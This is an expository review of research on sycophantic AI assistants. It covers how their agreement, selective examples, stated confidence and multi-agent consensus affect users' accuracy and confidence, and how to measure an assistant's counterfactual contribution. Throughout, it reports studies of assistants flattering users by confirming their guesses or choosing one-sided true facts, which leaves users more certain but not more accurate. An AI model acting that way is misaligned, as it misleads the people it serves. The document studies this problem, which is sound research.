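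An assistant can look deferential to its user when the third party used for comparison is a stranger, but not when it is an expert. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models how other people or models had supposedly answered a question. These answers were right half the time, whatever their source. On reading-comprehension questions, the models followed a wrong answer 37% of the time when it came from nine experts and 16% when it came from nine other language models. Trusting nine experts is normally sensible, and the models could not have detected that these answers were uninformative.

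Researchers also have to vary the order of the opinions. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026), models decided who had won a factual bet between the user and a friend. All four models favored the answer mentioned last, and they sided with the user more often when the user's answer came last. If researchers always put the user's view at the end of the prompt, they may mistake part of this order effect for deference to the user.

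### A more accurate assistant and a less accurate user

An assistant can give the user's view exactly the weight it deserves and still leave the user worse off. Suppose the user's and the assistant's errors are uncorrelated, and both have a variance of 100, so each is typically 10 days off. The user gives advice a weight of 0.25. If the assistant has not seen the user's view, the user's expected squared error after the advice is

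0.75² × 100 + 0.25² × 100 = 62.5

Now suppose the user states their view first and the assistant moves halfway towards it. This is the best thing the assistant can do for its own accuracy, since the two estimates are equally good, and its squared error falls from 100 to 50. But half of the advice is now the user's own view. When the user gives this advice a weight of 0.25, only 0.125 of the final answer comes from the assistant's independent estimate. The other 0.875 comes from the user, so the expected squared error is

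0.875² × 100 + 0.125² × 100 = 78.1

The assistant has become more accurate, but the user has become less accurate. The table extends the example to assistants that move further:

| How far the assistant moves towards the user's view | Assistant's squared error | User's final squared error | Ideal user's final squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 62.5 | 50 |
| Halfway | 50 | 78.1 | 50 |
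| 80% of the way | 68 | 90.5 | 50 |
| All the way | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An ideal user who knows how far the assistant has moved toward their view can work out its original estimate and average that with their own. If the assistant had moved 80% of the way, the average would lie in the same direction as its advice but 2.5 times as far from the user's view. The marginal information value is therefore the same in the first three rows, a reduction of 50 in squared error. It falls to zero only when the assistant copies the user completely.

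Real users rarely know how far the assistant has shifted its answer toward their own view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* shows that correlation neglect (treating the answer as if it were independent of their view) can then mislead even users who don't favor information that supports what they already think.

Whether the user loses accuracy depends on how much weight they give the advice. Someone who adopts all advice benefits when the assistant moves halfway towards their view, because their squared error falls from 100 to 50. In this example, users lose accuracy if they give the advice a weight of less than two-thirds. With the average weight of 0.39 from the meta-analysis, the squared error would rise from 52.4 to 68.6. The loss would be larger if users gave advice even less weight when it was close to their own view.

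An evaluation that scored only the assistant's answers would give a better score to the assistant that moves halfway, because its squared error is half as large. An assistant could let users benefit from both estimates by reporting them separately, as long as it makes the first before seeing the user's view. For instance, it could tell the manager that it estimates 12 weeks from the plan alone, and 10 weeks after taking the manager's estimate of 8 into account. The manager would then know that the two-week difference came from their own figure.

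## Confidence: why agreement can make users surer without making them more accurate

If an assistant tells a manager it is 90% sure that a project will take eight weeks, the manager may end up more or less sure than that. The assistant's confidence can indicate how much weight its advice deserves. The manager's confidence affects decisions such as whether to promise the client a date or ask someone else first. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who were more confident in their own planning were less likely to ask the AI for advice. A user who becomes too sure too early may therefore miss advice that would have helped.

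### Advisors who sound sure

*The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) notes that people tend to prefer confident advisors. This preference is reasonable if advisors are more accurate when they are more confident. Suppose an assistant says "definitely" on half of all questions and is right on 90% of those, and says "probably" on the rest and is right on 60%. A user who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of question can adopt the "definitely" answers, keep their own on the others, and be right 82.5% of the time. If the assistant said "definitely" every time, the user couldn't tell its better answers from its worse ones, and would still be right 75% of the time after following them all.

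People's confidence is often a useful sign of whether they are right. Koriat (2015) reports that the more confident members of a group are more likely to answer a given question correctly. But Koriat (2008) found that the relationship reverses on questions that most people get wrong. A possible reason is that people are more confident in widely shared answers because they reach them faster and choose them more consistently.

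Advisors can also gain influence by sounding precise. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave participants an advisor's forecasts, including some of COVID-19 deaths, with or without a confidence interval. In all but one study, participants were more likely to choose the advisor's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice or on whether the interval was 75% or 95%.

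*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested whether users rely on an assistant more sensibly when it admits doubt. In one condition, the researchers added hedges to all of the AI's wrong answers and none of its correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct answers hardly changed. A real assistant can't hedge this selectively, because it can't identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. In another condition, the AI hedged when its own estimates were uncertain, which happened on 29 wrong answers and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong answers fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant, and acceptance of the hedged correct answers fell from 87% to 49%. At those rates, hedging would stop a user from accepting about five of the wrong answers and about five of the correct ones.

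The way an assistant displays uncertainty can also affect users' confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked uncertainty on single tokens (the words or word fragments a model produces), marked it on the relations an answer describes, or gave one rating for the whole answer. Token marks made users agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. The other two displays lowered users' confidence in their final answers, but users who saw marks on relations also clicked fewer links and searched the web less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment with 400 people that tested disclaimers, highlighted tokens and advice that only implied its answer. All three reduced overreliance in some settings but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. In some conditions, participants became more confident after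 relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or the reverse.

An assistant's stated confidence also affects how confident its users are. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved toward the AI's stated confidence and stayed there after the AI was removed. The effect was weaker when people learned right away whether each decision was correct. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Their confidence differed less by whether the advice was correct, averaging about 5.8 for correct advice and 5.7 for incorrect advice.

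Agreement doesn't always make people more confident. In some of Woo's experiments, participants lost confidence after an advisor agreed with them, most consistently when the advisor was an expert who sounded much less sure than they were. Participants apparently took the expert's doubt as a reason to be less sure themselves.

Users without feedback have little chance to learn whether an assistant's confident tone is justified. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant's past helpfulness made it more persuasive only if participants had received feedback on their answers.

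### Advice chosen because it agrees

In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) ran a judge-advisor experiment in which participants estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, then saw three other people's estimates. Participants stated their confidence before and after seeing those estimates, and earned a bonus for accuracy. On half the trials, the researchers drew the three estimates at random from a pool of 100 from an earlier study. On the other half, they chose from the estimates in the pool closest to the participant's own.

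Selected advice made participants more confident, but random advice did not. Participants also chose to bet on their final estimates 58% of the time after selected advice and 42% after random advice. Yet their final estimates were more accurate after random advice.

Selected advice would have agreed with almost any first answer, as long as the pool contained similar guesses. Random estimates often conflict, but if four people's errors are independent and each person is typically off by 100 calories, their average is typically off by 50. A participant who averages four scattered estimates should therefore be surer of the result than of their own first guess. Yaniv and colleagues think people underestimate the value of independent opinions when they seem to conflict.

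Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) show with simulations in *How wise is the crowd* that people whose independent and unbiased estimates converge tend to be more accurate. In the calorie experiment, participants seem to have applied this rule to opinions selected for their agreement, even though they knew how each set of opinions had come about, according to a conference abstract by Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008). The experiment changed the label and the estimates together, so it doesn't show how much the label helped, and participants might have become even surer without it.

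Confidence can also be too low. In three later studies, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people who saw others' estimates before forming their own view were more accurate but less confident than people who already had one.

### One source repeated

Opinions can also agree because they come from the same source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments with 240 people each. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Two groups read four articles that said it would and one that said it wouldn't. For one of these groups, the four optimistic articles each cited a different expert, and for the other they all cited the same one. A third group read one article on each side. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

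The table shows how much higher the ratings were than in the group that read one article on each side:

| Topic | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| A tax policy in Sweden | +12 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, after participants had identified the sources | +14 | +11 |
| A bear on a school campus | +23 | +4 |

In the first three rows, four articles that shared one source were only slightly less convincing than four with separate sources, and none of the differences was statistically significant. After excluding the most extreme ratings, Yousif and colleagues did find a partial discount for the shared source in the third experiment.

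Participants could identify the sources well above chance, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition. In the tax experiment, the articles were student essays that all contained the same six facts, so four articles gave participants no more information than one. In another experiment, participants first said which kind of agreement was more believable, and half chose agreement among separate sources. Even in this half, ratings rose by 20 points when separate sources agreed and 14 points when the agreement came from a single source, which was not a significant difference. But that comparison included only about 80 people, so they may have discounted the single source somewhat.

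Readers might reasonably infer that an expert cited by four journalists must be good, but that inference is less plausible when the citations come from students who had to cite someone. The bear experiment shows that people can discount repetition when it is obvious that only one person witnessed something. The number of independent sources is less clear for forecasts and policy judgments, which are also the kind of question people bring to an assistant. A manager who reads "eight weeks" in a project plan, in a colleague's email about the plan and in an assistant's summary of both still has only one source.

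### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

An assistant can create agreement by choosing which evidence to show. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths show how this can make users overconfident even if they reason correctly from what they see. Their argument has four steps:

1. The user has some evidence and gives each possible explanation a probability.
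2. The user picks an explanation, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the assistant.
3. The assistant gives an example of what one would expect to see if that explanation were true. An impartial assistant would draw the example from reality.
4. The user assumes that the example does come from reality and updates all the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

Imagine 100 managers who each think a supplier has a 60% chance of being reliable, meaning that 80% of its deliveries arrive on time, and a 40% chance of being unreliable, meaning that only 20% do. Sixty tell the assistant that the supplier seems reliable, 40 say it seems unreliable, and all ask for an example of a past delivery. The assistant describes an on-time delivery to 48 of the 60 and to 8 of the 40. Those 56 managers raise their probability that the supplier is reliable to 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or 86%. The other 44 hear about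 a late delivery and lower theirs to 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or 27%, which leaves the average at 60%.

A manager who gives these probabilities should expect an on-time example 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and the assistant supplies one that often. In general, the chance of any example d, averaged over the explanations h that users pick, is the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all h. This sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and the average belief doesn't change.

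But individual managers have become surer:

| Where the example comes from | Average belief that the supplier is reliable | Average confidence in the favored explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No example yet | 60% | 60% |
| The manager's stated view | 60% | 80% |
| Reality, if the supplier is reliable | 74% | 83% |
| Reality, if the supplier is unreliable | 39% | 75% |

Confidence rises by similar amounts whether the examples come from reality or from the manager's view, but only examples from reality bring the average belief closer to the truth. A manager who keeps stating the same view and receiving matching examples will approach complete certainty, even if the view is wrong.

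The average stays the same only because of the second step. If all 100 managers stated the view they found more likely, 80 of them would hear about an on-time delivery. Their average belief would then rise to 74% even if the supplier were unreliable.

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 rule-discovery task. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. After the first and second rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that was meant to help. If someone guesses "increases by two", 8-10-12 fits the guess, but 2-8-14 shows that it is too narrow.

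| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (default assistant) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth condition, the researchers told the AI to validate participants' thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% found the rule. Users of the default assistant became slightly more confident, although about 94% ended with a wrong answer. Random sequences helped far more people find the rule but made the group as a whole much less confident, which was mostly appropriate because about 70% were still wrong.

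More people dropped out of the random condition before the final rating (16%, compared with 2% in the confirming condition), but this can't explain the gap in confidence. Even if every missing participant had gained 100 points, the average change would still have been about −32. There is weaker evidence that people are less likely to find the rule with confirming sequences than with contradicting ones, because the difference in how many found it (8.4% compared with 14.1%) was not statistically significant.

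The experiment also had no condition without AI. The abstract says that ordinary model behavior "suppressed discovery", but the results show this only in comparison with other AI-supplied sequences. People who worked on 2-4-6 on their own might have done no better than the default assistant's users, and their confidence might also have risen by a few points over three rounds.

### Users who expect agreement

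The managers in the supplier example go wrong because they don't know how the assistant chooses its examples. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who allow for how the chatbot chooses what to tell them. In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question. The chatbot then reports either a randomly chosen relevant fact or the claim, true or false, that best supports the user's opinion. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer within 100 rounds.

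When users suspected nothing and the chatbot always supported their opinion, this happened in half of the conversations. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate, but a sycophantic chatbot still raised it because it could choose which truths to mention.

Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic could estimate from its replies how often it was, and they did much better. When 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, they still reached false certainty more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. At higher percentages, false certainty became less common because users noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. True but selectively chosen claims misled these users more often than fabricated ones did, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

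Bayes' rule keeps the remaining risk small on average. Users who start undecided and understand how the chatbot works can reach 99% certainty of a wrong answer in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots. Users who allow for sycophancy also still lack the evidence that the chatbot leaves out. When the simulated chatbot was highly sycophantic, informed users mostly stayed near 50%, where they had started.

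The calorie experiment suggests that real people may not be so careful. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people who talked to a mildly sycophantic assistant became more accurate as well as more confident, which is consistent with users allowing for some of its bias.

### Panels of AI advisors

Users who distrust one assistant can ask several. If three independent advisors are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree. If the three are copies of one advisor, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time.

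*More Isn't Always Better* compared panels of one, three and five AI advisors. The advisors were simple models trained on the same data, and each was right on 35 of 50 cases. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. With three advisors instead of one, accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on income and from 64% to 68% on dating. It did not change significantly on reoffending. Five advisors gave no further benefit.

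Participants' confidence rose in most groups, whatever the size of the panel. In the dating task, it rose by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale with one advisor and by only 0.13 with three, although participants with three advisors made more accurate predictions.

Unanimous panels were especially persuasive. In the income task, when participants were right and most of a three-advisor panel was wrong, they kept their answer 60% of the time if the panel was split but only 21% of the time if it was unanimous. Participants who started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous, compared with 46% when it was split. Unanimity can justify some of this extra trust, but less than it would if the advisors had learned from separate data.

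In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied how confidence develops during a group chat. They had 127 people discuss factual claims and policy preferences with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them throughout. A third condition began with the same split, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

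On factual claims, participants who faced three opponents changed their opinions most and quickly became more confident. By the end, those who had watched the agents change sides were more confident than those whose panel stayed split. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the underlying information hasn't changed. But three opponents make more arguments than one does, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of agreement from that of the arguments. The reported results don't include accuracy, so the extra confidence may have been justified in some cases.

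Some participants dismissed agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. Lee and Lee recommend that interfaces show whether agents share sources or memory. Such labels may not be enough, because the people who read about Japan's economy hardly discounted a repeated source even just after identifying it.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Evaluators can check whether an assistant has made users too sure by comparing the change in their confidence with the change in their accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a large gap between the two. In the experiment that measured confidence, 812 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could say they didn't know. The researchers had chosen questions on which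 the AI's advice was almost always wrong.

When participants weren't paid for accuracy, average confidence was 75.9 among those who could consult an AI and 29.6 among those who couldn't, but the share of correct answers was only 10% with AI, compared with 28% without it. The share of "I don't know" responses was 1% with AI and 17% without. When participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, confidence was still 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without. Because the researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong, these results show how strongly bad advice can affect confidence, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

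Accuracy can also rise without a rise in confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37% of the time on their own and 50% after seeing an AI's answer, but their confidence barely changed. An explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) found that not watching the relevant part of a short video lowered people's accuracy on questions about it by 30 percentage points when they worked alone, but by only 5 points when they had AI. Their confidence was almost the same either way.

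To make the comparison exact, researchers have to ask for confidence as a probability, since a point on a seven-point scale has no equivalent in percentage points of accuracy. They also have to include questions on which the assistant disagreed. The earlier example of a user who is right 70% of the time, with an equally accurate independent assistant or a copying one, shows why. The last column assumes that the user takes both assistants to be independent:

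| Assistant's answer | Share of questions | User's answers that are correct | User's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assistant agrees | 58% | 84% | 84% |
| Independent assistant disagrees | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Copying assistant agrees | 100% | 70% | 84% |

Over all questions, the independent assistant leaves both average confidence and accuracy at 70%, while the copying assistant raises confidence by 14 points without changing accuracy. Comparing the change in confidence with the change in accuracy therefore identifies the copying assistant. But on the questions where the assistant agrees with the user, both assistants raise confidence by 14 points without changing any answers, so accuracy can't change. An evaluator who looked only at those questions would wrongly conclude that the independent assistant had made the user overconfident.

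Comparing the level of confidence with the level of accuracy avoids this mistake. Users are 84% sure when either assistant agrees with them, but 84% of their answers are correct when the independent assistant agrees and only 70% when the copying assistant does. The comparison also shows when users start out too unsure of themselves. If someone is right 70% of the time but only 60% sure, a ten-point rise in confidence makes it match their accuracy, even if none of their answers improve.

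## Counterfactual contribution: what would have happened without the assistant

An assistant's counterfactual contribution is the difference in decision quality between users who had the assistant and comparable users who had a stated alternative instead. It includes every way the assistant affects a decision, such as supplying information, correcting a habitual mistake or making the user think again. The same assistant can contribute a lot or nothing, depending on the alternative.

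Suppose a firm asks 500 managers how long their projects will take. It then randomly assigns them to five groups, which do different things before promising the client a date:

| What the managers do before promising | Average error of the promised date | Assistant's contribution compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Promise straight away | 3.0 weeks | 1.0 week |
| Estimate a second time | 2.8 weeks | 0.8 weeks |
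| Search the web | 2.2 weeks | 0.2 weeks |
| Ask a colleague | 1.9 weeks | −0.1 weeks |
| Ask the assistant | 2.0 weeks | |

A freelancer who would otherwise decide alone could expect the assistant to reduce the error by a week. A firm whose managers already consult each other would lose a little accuracy if it replaced those conversations with the assistant, although it might save time.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable. If the managers had chosen whether to use the assistant, those with the hardest projects might have used it, and their large errors would have made it look harmful. Different managers would do different things without the assistant, so researchers can tell a control group to do whatever they normally do.

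### The second attempt

Many studies of AI advice have no control group and compare users' answers before and after the advice. In the example, that comparison would credit the assistant with a full week, because its users' average error fell from 3.0 weeks to 2.0. But the managers who only estimated again also improved, by 0.2 weeks. This is the reconsideration effect, the change in an answer's quality that comes from answering a second time with no advice:

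change from before to after = reconsideration effect + contribution compared with a second attempt

People can improve an answer without new information because their guesses vary. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for an unannounced second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The second guesses were less accurate than the first, but the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either. Averaging gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of a second opinion from someone else when the second guess was immediate, and roughly a third when it came three weeks later.

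These fractions give a rough idea of how correlated the errors in a person's two guesses are. Averaging two guesses removes (1 − r) ÷ 2 of the squared error, where r is the correlation between their errors. If other people's errors were independent of one's own, a tenth of the benefit would mean a correlation of 0.9 for immediate guesses, and a third would mean about 0.67 after three weeks.

The reconsideration effect can be positive or negative. Users tend to do slightly worse if they replace their first answer with a fresh guess, and slightly better if they settle between the two. If the effect is negative, a before-and-after comparison understates the assistant's contribution.

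In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked participants to estimate the dates of historical events twice. For the second estimate, some were told to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and consider whether it was too early or too late. Averaging the two guesses reduced their error by about 4%, but made almost no difference for participants who simply guessed again. Averaging with another participant's guess reduced the error more than either method.

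An assistant that asks "What could make this take longer?" might produce the same gain without having any information about the project. To test whether an assistant does more than that, researchers could give the control group Herzog and Hertwig's instructions on a printed card and the same amount of time as the assistant's users.

### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the broadest comparison with unaided decisions. The study included about 1,500 people in the United States and 30 tasks, such as dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating someone's tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. The tasks came from an earlier project by other researchers, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

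Each participant did ten of the tasks. For each one, they read the description, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided straight away or first chatted with an assistant for two and a half to four minutes. The assistant was GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions to keep its replies short. In some chats it also had instructions to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The opening message, which participants could edit but usually didn't, stated which way they leaned.

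The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. A gap that grows means that the assistant pushes people further the way they were already going. The table shows the changes compared with deciding straight away, in standard deviations:

| | Default assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
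| Change in the gap between opposite-leaning users | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Change in error on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Change in confidence on tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Change in confidence on other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Without a chat, the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default assistant favored each user's leaning but still closed about a fifth of that gap, with both sides moving inward by about the same amount. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change in many individual tasks could be due to chance. The more sycophantic assistant left the gap about the same size.

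The results for accuracy come from only seven tasks. The improvement with the default assistant remained after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. With the more sycophantic assistant, the improvement shrank to 0.04 after the same adjustment and was no longer statistically significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two assistants at the 5% level in either analysis. But on the tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic assistant clearly raised confidence more and did less to bring opposite sides together.

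### Information or extra thinking time

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the assistant brought people closer together mainly by informing them. The smaller errors and the transcripts both support this. Opposite-leaning users ended up closer together when the assistant stated more checkable facts, gave a larger share of opposing arguments or, on tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number near that answer. These are correlations within chats, so users' own messages could have affected both what the assistant wrote and what they later chose.

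The researchers also tested whether people simply benefited from more time to think. The length of the chat did not predict how far users converged, but this is weak evidence because nearly all the chats lasted about three minutes. The estimated effect of each extra minute was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.12 standard deviations either way, so if each minute had the same effect, three minutes of thinking could account for the whole 0.22 reduction. The control group decided without a pause, so the experiment doesn't show what a second attempt would have achieved.

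Comparing the two assistants is more informative, because users spent the same time with both and started from the same default messages. The default assistant reduced the gap by 0.18 standard deviations more than the more sycophantic one, and that difference must come from what the assistants wrote. Reconsidering the question could still have brought people together in both groups, with the more sycophantic replies cancelling the gain in one.

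Some of the convergence could also be noise. In a yes-or-no task, most people who lean towards one answer choose it, so random changes of mind mostly switch them to the other answer and make the two sides look closer. Three of the tasks had only two options, and when the researchers replaced those choices with participants' stated certainty, the reduction in the gap fell from 0.22 to 0.14. Noise can't explain the gain in accuracy, because random changes would normally make errors larger.

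### Users who allow for the slant

In the paper's model, users subtract the slant they expect from the assistant's advice before updating their beliefs. The model shows how an assistant can favor both sides and still bring their views closer together.

For example, one manager expects a project to take 6 weeks and another expects 14, a gap of 8 weeks. The assistant's evidence points to 10 weeks. Each manager corrects the assistant's figure for the slant they expect and then averages it with their own:

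| Actual slant | Expected slant | What the assistant tells them | Final estimates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 and 10 weeks | 8 and 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 and 12 weeks | 8 and 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 and 14 weeks | 7 and 13 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2 weeks | None | 8 and 12 weeks | 7 and 13 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 6 weeks | None | 4 and 16 weeks | 5 and 15 weeks | 10 weeks |

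The third row resembles the more sycophantic assistant, which weakened the convergence in the experiment. The two managers' views move apart only when the part of the slant they don't expect is larger than the distance between each manager's view and the evidence.

The model also predicts that people who are used to AI systems will converge more, because they know what slant to expect. Among participants who used AI at least weekly, the default assistant reduced the gap by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among the rest. But frequent users also found the chats more useful, so they may simply have listened more. The model explains the results, but the experiment didn't measure how much slant users expected.

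A survey described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and most predicted the opposite result. About 85% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic. Asked what would happen if it was, 82% said it would push opposite-leaning users further apart, and only 10% predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The survey drew attention to sycophancy just before asking for these predictions, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

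### Why agreeable assistants can help in one experiment and hinder in another

These results don't necessarily conflict with the rule-discovery experiment, in which few users of a default assistant found the rule. The 30-task experiment had a group without AI, but the rule-discovery experiment did not, and an assistant can be better than no assistant while being much worse than a less agreeable one. Where the two experiments make a similar comparison, their results are compatible, since making the assistant more agreeable also reduced its effect on users' choices in the 30 tasks.

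The assistants also offered different kinds of information. In the 30 tasks, an assistant could explain how tax brackets work or point out a risk the user had overlooked, which is useful even in a reply that mostly agrees with the user. In the rule task, users had little information besides the assistant's example sequences. Users can discount an argument more easily than an example, because they can see which side an argument favors but may not know how the assistant chose the example.

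The 30-task result may not extend to all the decisions people bring to an assistant. The chats were short, the stakes were a few dollars at most in many tasks, and participants had only just formed their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved, such as in politics or conflicts between groups. Most of the tasks also had no correct answer, so convergence on them doesn't by itself show that anyone decided better.

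### Web search as the alternative

Many people who consult an assistant would otherwise have searched the web. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk et al., 2025) compared the two in a study of 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again. For the research, some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine.

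Each participant also rated statements twice on the two topics they didn't research, which provides a baseline for the second attempt. Research increased belief in true statements relative to false ones by 0.26 more than re-rating alone did (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). For comparison, participants rated true statements 0.67 above false ones on average. The gain from research differed by only 0.02 between AI and web search (−0.09 to 0.13).

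The assistants therefore contributed a clear gain in knowledge compared with a second attempt, and about none compared with a web search. Participants spent an average of 17.9 minutes on their research with AI and 19.8 minutes with a search engine. If both methods lead to equally good answers, the assistants' contribution over a web search is the time saved, about two minutes.

The unresearched topics are an imperfect baseline because participants had just spent nearly twenty minutes researching other political questions, which may have made them more careful about all the statements. But this would affect both groups, so it is unlikely to explain why AI and web search came out equal.

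In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever users already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction measurably changed how much people learned compared with the ordinary GPT-4o. In the 30-task experiment, by contrast, a more sycophantic assistant had less effect on choices. But that experiment measured choices rather than learning, and a reply can support someone's view on immigration and still contain correct facts about it.

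In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative survey experiments, one on US crime rates and one on vaccine safety, and randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or neither. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no outside help, but on most measures they did about as well as people who used Google. The exception was comprehension of the material they had looked up, which was higher with ChatGPT. Comparing ChatGPT users only with the group that had no help would have made the chatbot look much more valuable.

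Chatbots and search engines have both changed since these trials. The chatbots in the UK study lacked the web access that newer ones usually have, and many search engines now place an AI-written summary above their results. A new trial that gave its control group an ordinary search engine would therefore partly compare chatbots with AI-written summaries.

### Medical questions and people's usual sources

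In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do next, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Those in the control group chose whatever they would normally use at home, which for many was a search engine.

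When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The model's own accuracy was therefore a poor guide to its contribution. Part of the difference arose because users didn't tell the model about all the symptoms in the written scenario. In other cases, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user left it out of their answer. Neither problem appears when researchers test a model on complete scenarios.

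The participants imagined symptoms from a description, and people who are actually ill may notice and report more. The models are also several generations old. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms, which would increase its contribution even if its medical knowledge stayed the same.

### Personal advice compared with a chat about hobbies

For personal problems, even a conversation with no useful advice may make people feel better. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used such a conversation as its comparison. In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests.

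Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice. In the control group, which had chatted about hobbies, 59.5% said the same, since those chats can also produce suggestions. People were slightly more likely to follow advice when the assistant had their personal details (77.7%) than when it didn't (73.6%). Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

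The advice temporarily lowered well-being, but at the follow-up, well-being did not differ between people who had received it and the control group. Dangerous advice does not explain this. The researchers reviewed the messages that an automatic filter had flagged and judged only 0.09% of the assistant's messages potentially harmful, and the filter had kept those from participants.

Because the control group also talked to the assistant, the trial could separate the effect of the advice from that of talking to a friendly chatbot. Comparing well-being only before and after the conversation could not have done this. But the trial had no group that went without a conversation, so it doesn't show whether either conversation was better than none. The assistant could also be compared with a friend or a counselor, which would probably be a harder test.

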